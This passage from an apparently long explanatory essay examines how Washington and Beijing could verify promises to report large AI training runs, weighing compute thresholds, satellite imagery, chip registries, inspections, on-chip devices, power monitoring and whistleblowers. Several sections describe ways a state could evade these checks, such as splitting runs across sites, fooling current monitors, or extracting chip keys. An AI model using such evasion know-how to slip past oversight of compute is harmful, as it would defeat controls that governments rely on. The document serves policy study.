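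| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 | 11 kilowatts |

Eight chips fit in a single server. A 60-fold gain two years in a row seems unlikely, and a secret project would have to know the improved methods, which companies don't always publish. But even at the lowest estimate, the project would shrink by almost 90 per cent in two years.

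These gains are a reason to keep lowering the threshold, but the two governments would also have a reason to raise it. According to the UN document, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, so a fixed threshold soon covers many ordinary models. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it applies to only a few systems. A rising threshold would still warn a rival of the largest runs, which may be enough to prevent some surprises, but it would miss a cheap copy of last year's most dangerous model.

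MIRI's draft sets much lower thresholds because it aims to stop dangerous development altogether. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². On the assumptions used here, 290 chips could reach the prohibited level in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list the draft's limit for unmonitored hardware as 16 H100 chips, which would take about five years to reach that level. A limit that low is safer, but inspectors would have to find groups of chips small enough to fit in a cupboard.

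### Satellites and electricity records

A government can look for a rival's data centres from space without asking permission. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the cooling equipment makes them recognisable. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need the cooling towers or large chillers of a much bigger building. But a site with 1,000 chips can use chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

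Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a study in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it suggests that a rival could find a training run in one 40-megawatt building. The rival might miss the same run if it were split across six sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing seven megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wanted to cheat to consider such a split, because developers are getting better at training one model across distant sites.

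Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays steady day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and a rival would need the other country's power companies to cooperate. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would mistake other computing for AI training.

Satellites and electricity records can be used now without revealing much beyond a site's location and size. But they would not detect the sample run if it occupied one part of a huge data centre that mostly serves customers.

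### Records of chip sales

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it to its first data centre. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry of chip owners and locations could be ready in less than a year.

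Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for about 35 simultaneous runs of the sample size. Deliberate hiding would make chips harder to trace, and they can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

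Records from Nvidia and its suppliers would cover less of China's compute as China buys more Chinese-made chips, so the United States would also need access to Chinese factories.

A compute registry shows how much computing power each company has and where it is, but not how the company uses it. The amount and location are sensitive information in both countries. Beijing has another reason to withhold them, because an honest list would include any chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Washington could then use a safety agreement to enforce those controls.

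### Inspectors

Inspections could start soon if the two governments let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors check a random sample of the declared chips in each data centre and leave cameras behind to make sure no chips go missing. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour.

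Inspectors would catch an operator who declared 20,000 chips and had 30,000, but they couldn't tell from looking at a rack whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also couldn't inspect a site they didn't know about. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to open military data centres, though he points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. That precedent is encouraging, but an AI model is software and so easier to steal than a missile. A dishonest inspector with a few minutes at the right machine might copy the model or install a way to do so later.

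The bluntest method is for the owner to turn the chips off and for inspectors to confirm only that they have no power. This exposes almost no secrets. It might suit a complete ban, but it would be far too expensive for verifying a promise to give notice.

### Checking the work of each chip

An operator could instead try to show that its chips had no time left for a secret run. The sample run takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for about 92 per cent of them before a rival could rule out the run. If the governments lowered the threshold ninefold to keep up with two years of threefold annual gains, the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

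The rival would also have to confirm that the account was true, for example by re-running some of the declared jobs on computers both sides trusted. *OVIG* (2026) explains that this is awkward for training because well-optimized systems don't produce exactly the same numbers twice, so the checker needs a way to tell an innocent difference from a lie. *SciCheck* (2026) tested such a check on models with about 300,000 parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. The check took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, largely because the checker needed its own complete training run for comparison. If checking took twice as much computation as training, checking the sample run would occupy 29,000 trusted chips for 200 days.

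Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips or into and out of a data centre, can show whether the traffic matches the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record this traffic for both sides. The design is still schematic and doesn't try to find undeclared chips. Taps also expose more information than other verification methods, because the traffic can include the model's weights and customers' data.

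Measuring electricity inside the data centre is less intrusive. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a coil around a chip's power cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a program to the recordings of permitted work so that it would flag anything unusual. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a test where the operator alternated training with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

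It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, separate monitors on 29,000 chips would raise about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine the signals from many chips. An operator could also cheat by running forbidden training while inspectors recorded what was meant to be normal work. Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

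Scher and Thiergart propose physically limiting the connections between chips, which wouldn't require anyone to read code. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the constant exchange of corrections that large-scale training normally needs. The limit would require only small changes to existing technology. But Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, so the limit may become less effective.

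### Devices built into chips

A device on each chip could count operations and report when a run passed a set threshold. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari thinks they are a weak defence against an owner who wants to cheat. Aarne and Petrie discuss a small processor that would sit with the AI chip inside a case that disables the chip if someone tries to open it.

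The same device could also confirm a chip's location. A server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, someone could extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and use it on another machine. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed the tamper-resistant version among the technologies that need research.

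Each government would also have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a backdoor in the device. Beijing has already shown this fear over American tests of H200 chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries design the device together and justify every choice to each other. The countries could also put two processors in each device, one made by each side, and have the device lock if the processors disagreed. Or each country could build the protective case for the other's chips, giving both a reason to make the cases hard to open.

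Inspectors would still have to check that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one finished device in every 1,000. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. With 29,000, detection would be practically certain. For the figures in the table, the chance would be about 96 per cent with 3,200 devices and 55 per cent with 800. But a thief may need only one compromised device to copy a model, and the inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

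A device that worked as intended would expose very little, since it could report only a total or a yes or no. But old chips wouldn't have one. Ansari gives estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for them to spread widely enough. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would need about 70 after five and a half years and fewer than five after eight. Few trends last that long, but tracking old chips would still matter because far fewer of them could eventually be enough for such a model.

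### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret training run depends on people to order it, build it and keep it going, and any of them could reveal it. An engineer might tell a foreign inspector that the operator had falsified its records, which no satellite could detect. Interviews can uncover similar problems when two people's accounts don't match. Whistleblowing and interviews can be used whatever the size of the data centre, and neither needs new technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, nevertheless call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

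Barnett thinks governments would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret project without anyone noticing, since relatively few people can advance the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including several for finding covert projects. Such methods will probably become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know about each project.

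Employees also know much more than whether a training run took place, so an interview about one run could turn into questions about how the company trains its models. Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes with protection against state retaliation. It is hard to imagine either country protecting an engineer who told the other about a secret military project, since the engineer's government would probably call this spying.

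### What a count of operations misses

A developer can improve a model after the main training run or without a large run at all. Ansari lists four loopholes in compute thresholds: a developer can train a finished model a little further, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after training it below the threshold, or let it work longer on each problem. Suppose a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 3 × 10²⁵ to train it on difficult tasks. The total would be over the threshold, but the company could say it had done two runs, neither of which it had to report.

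Governments could close this gap by adding up every stage of a model's training. MIRI's draft instead sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training after the main run. Neither rule covers a model that becomes more capable because it is given more computing time to answer. Barnett says governments might have to monitor how developers use their models as well as how they train them. He also notes that very long computations may need large data centres, which a monitoring system would already cover.

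Published models create a similar problem. Once a company has released a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can build on them without doing a training run they would have to report. Barnett says the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The promise might still give warning of the original run, but it wouldn't cover what other people later did with the model. This matters particularly for China's many open models.

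### Companies hold the evidence

The gap that Lee and Hedlin describe in incident reporting also affects notices, because private companies hold most of the evidence. A US executive order required companies to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't solve the verification problem. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, was written by someone who used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the American government. Those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies write that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt certain controls. Because this wording only states a belief, nobody can show that a company has broken it.

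Cloud companies already keep some useful records, logging which chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill accurately. Ansari rates using these records as possible now, but if a customer spreads a training run across several providers, each sees only its own part. The records also leave out companies that train models on their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even if both governments supervised their companies well, each would still have to convince the other that it was doing so. Their analysis leaves this problem open.

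### Openness and secrecy

A rival that sees only the outside of a data centre can't rule out a secret training run. If it sees the code, the training data and the model's weights, it can check almost anything, but it could also use them to build the same model. One leak of this kind could remove much of the American lead. MIRI's draft lists the loss of that lead and the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of an agreement.

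China has different secrets to protect. Inspectors might learn how few advanced chips it has, how well its own chips work, or which foreign data centres it relies on. A country that is behind may not want its rival to know by how much, for much the same reason that Chinese scholars give for secrecy about missiles. Washington could also use what it learned to choose its next export controls.

Better security against outsiders would make both governments less nervous about inspections, but AI companies' security started out weak. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none of them could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a state, from stealing a model. Data centres are still easier to check than weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify many AI agreements, but severe political difficulties in verifying detailed rules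 for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

### Checks that reveal only compliance

Engineers are trying to avoid this choice by designing checks that answer one narrow question. For the sample promise, the question would be whether any run had passed 10²⁶ operations without notice. The operator would feed its records, code and data into a sealed computer that both governments had examined. The computer would run a program that both had approved and output only "yes" or "no", so neither government would see the material.

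Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls this "structured transparency". Amodo is a hardware company that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in their success. It is testing network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs another testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. These experiments are useful, but a rack holds a tiny fraction of the 29,000 chips in the sample run.

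Belfield describes a simpler check that would reveal even less, only whether a chip is in use. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This would work best on chips the operator has declared idle, because a chip doing legitimate work may also be too busy to respond.

Sealed computers that both countries trust remain a research problem. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Nvidia's chips can already run some work in a protected mode that hides it from the machine's owner, but according to Ansari this didn't yet work across many chips. Researchers also haven't finished developing on-chip operation counters that can resist a hostile state, efficient proofs of how a company trained a model, or ways to prove that no copy of a model has survived. Satellites,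 chip registries, inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes are mostly ready, but each either misses too much or requires more access than the two governments are likely to allow now.

Combining verification methods could work better than relying on any one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: features in chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret run, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. In practice, some methods would fail together, because inspectors could not have installed taps or sensors in a data centre they never found.

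Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari compares the task with nuclear inspections, which aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible. Scher and Thiergart would like verification to make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times longer. A 100-day run would then take at least 27 years, so few governments would attempt it.

Verification can be less exact for a promise to give notice than for a ban, because a government that misses one training run hasn't necessarily let its rival gain a decisive advantage. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. With enough political will, two governments could start with inspectors, declared chip counts and interviews at their largest data centres, and add confidential checks as engineers finished them. These measures would catch a careless company or a large run at a known site, but they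 would give much less protection against a state determined to hide a small run.

Scholars from the two countries have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification, and argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which Washington and Beijing can cooperate. Neither government has said publicly that it would let the other check anything.
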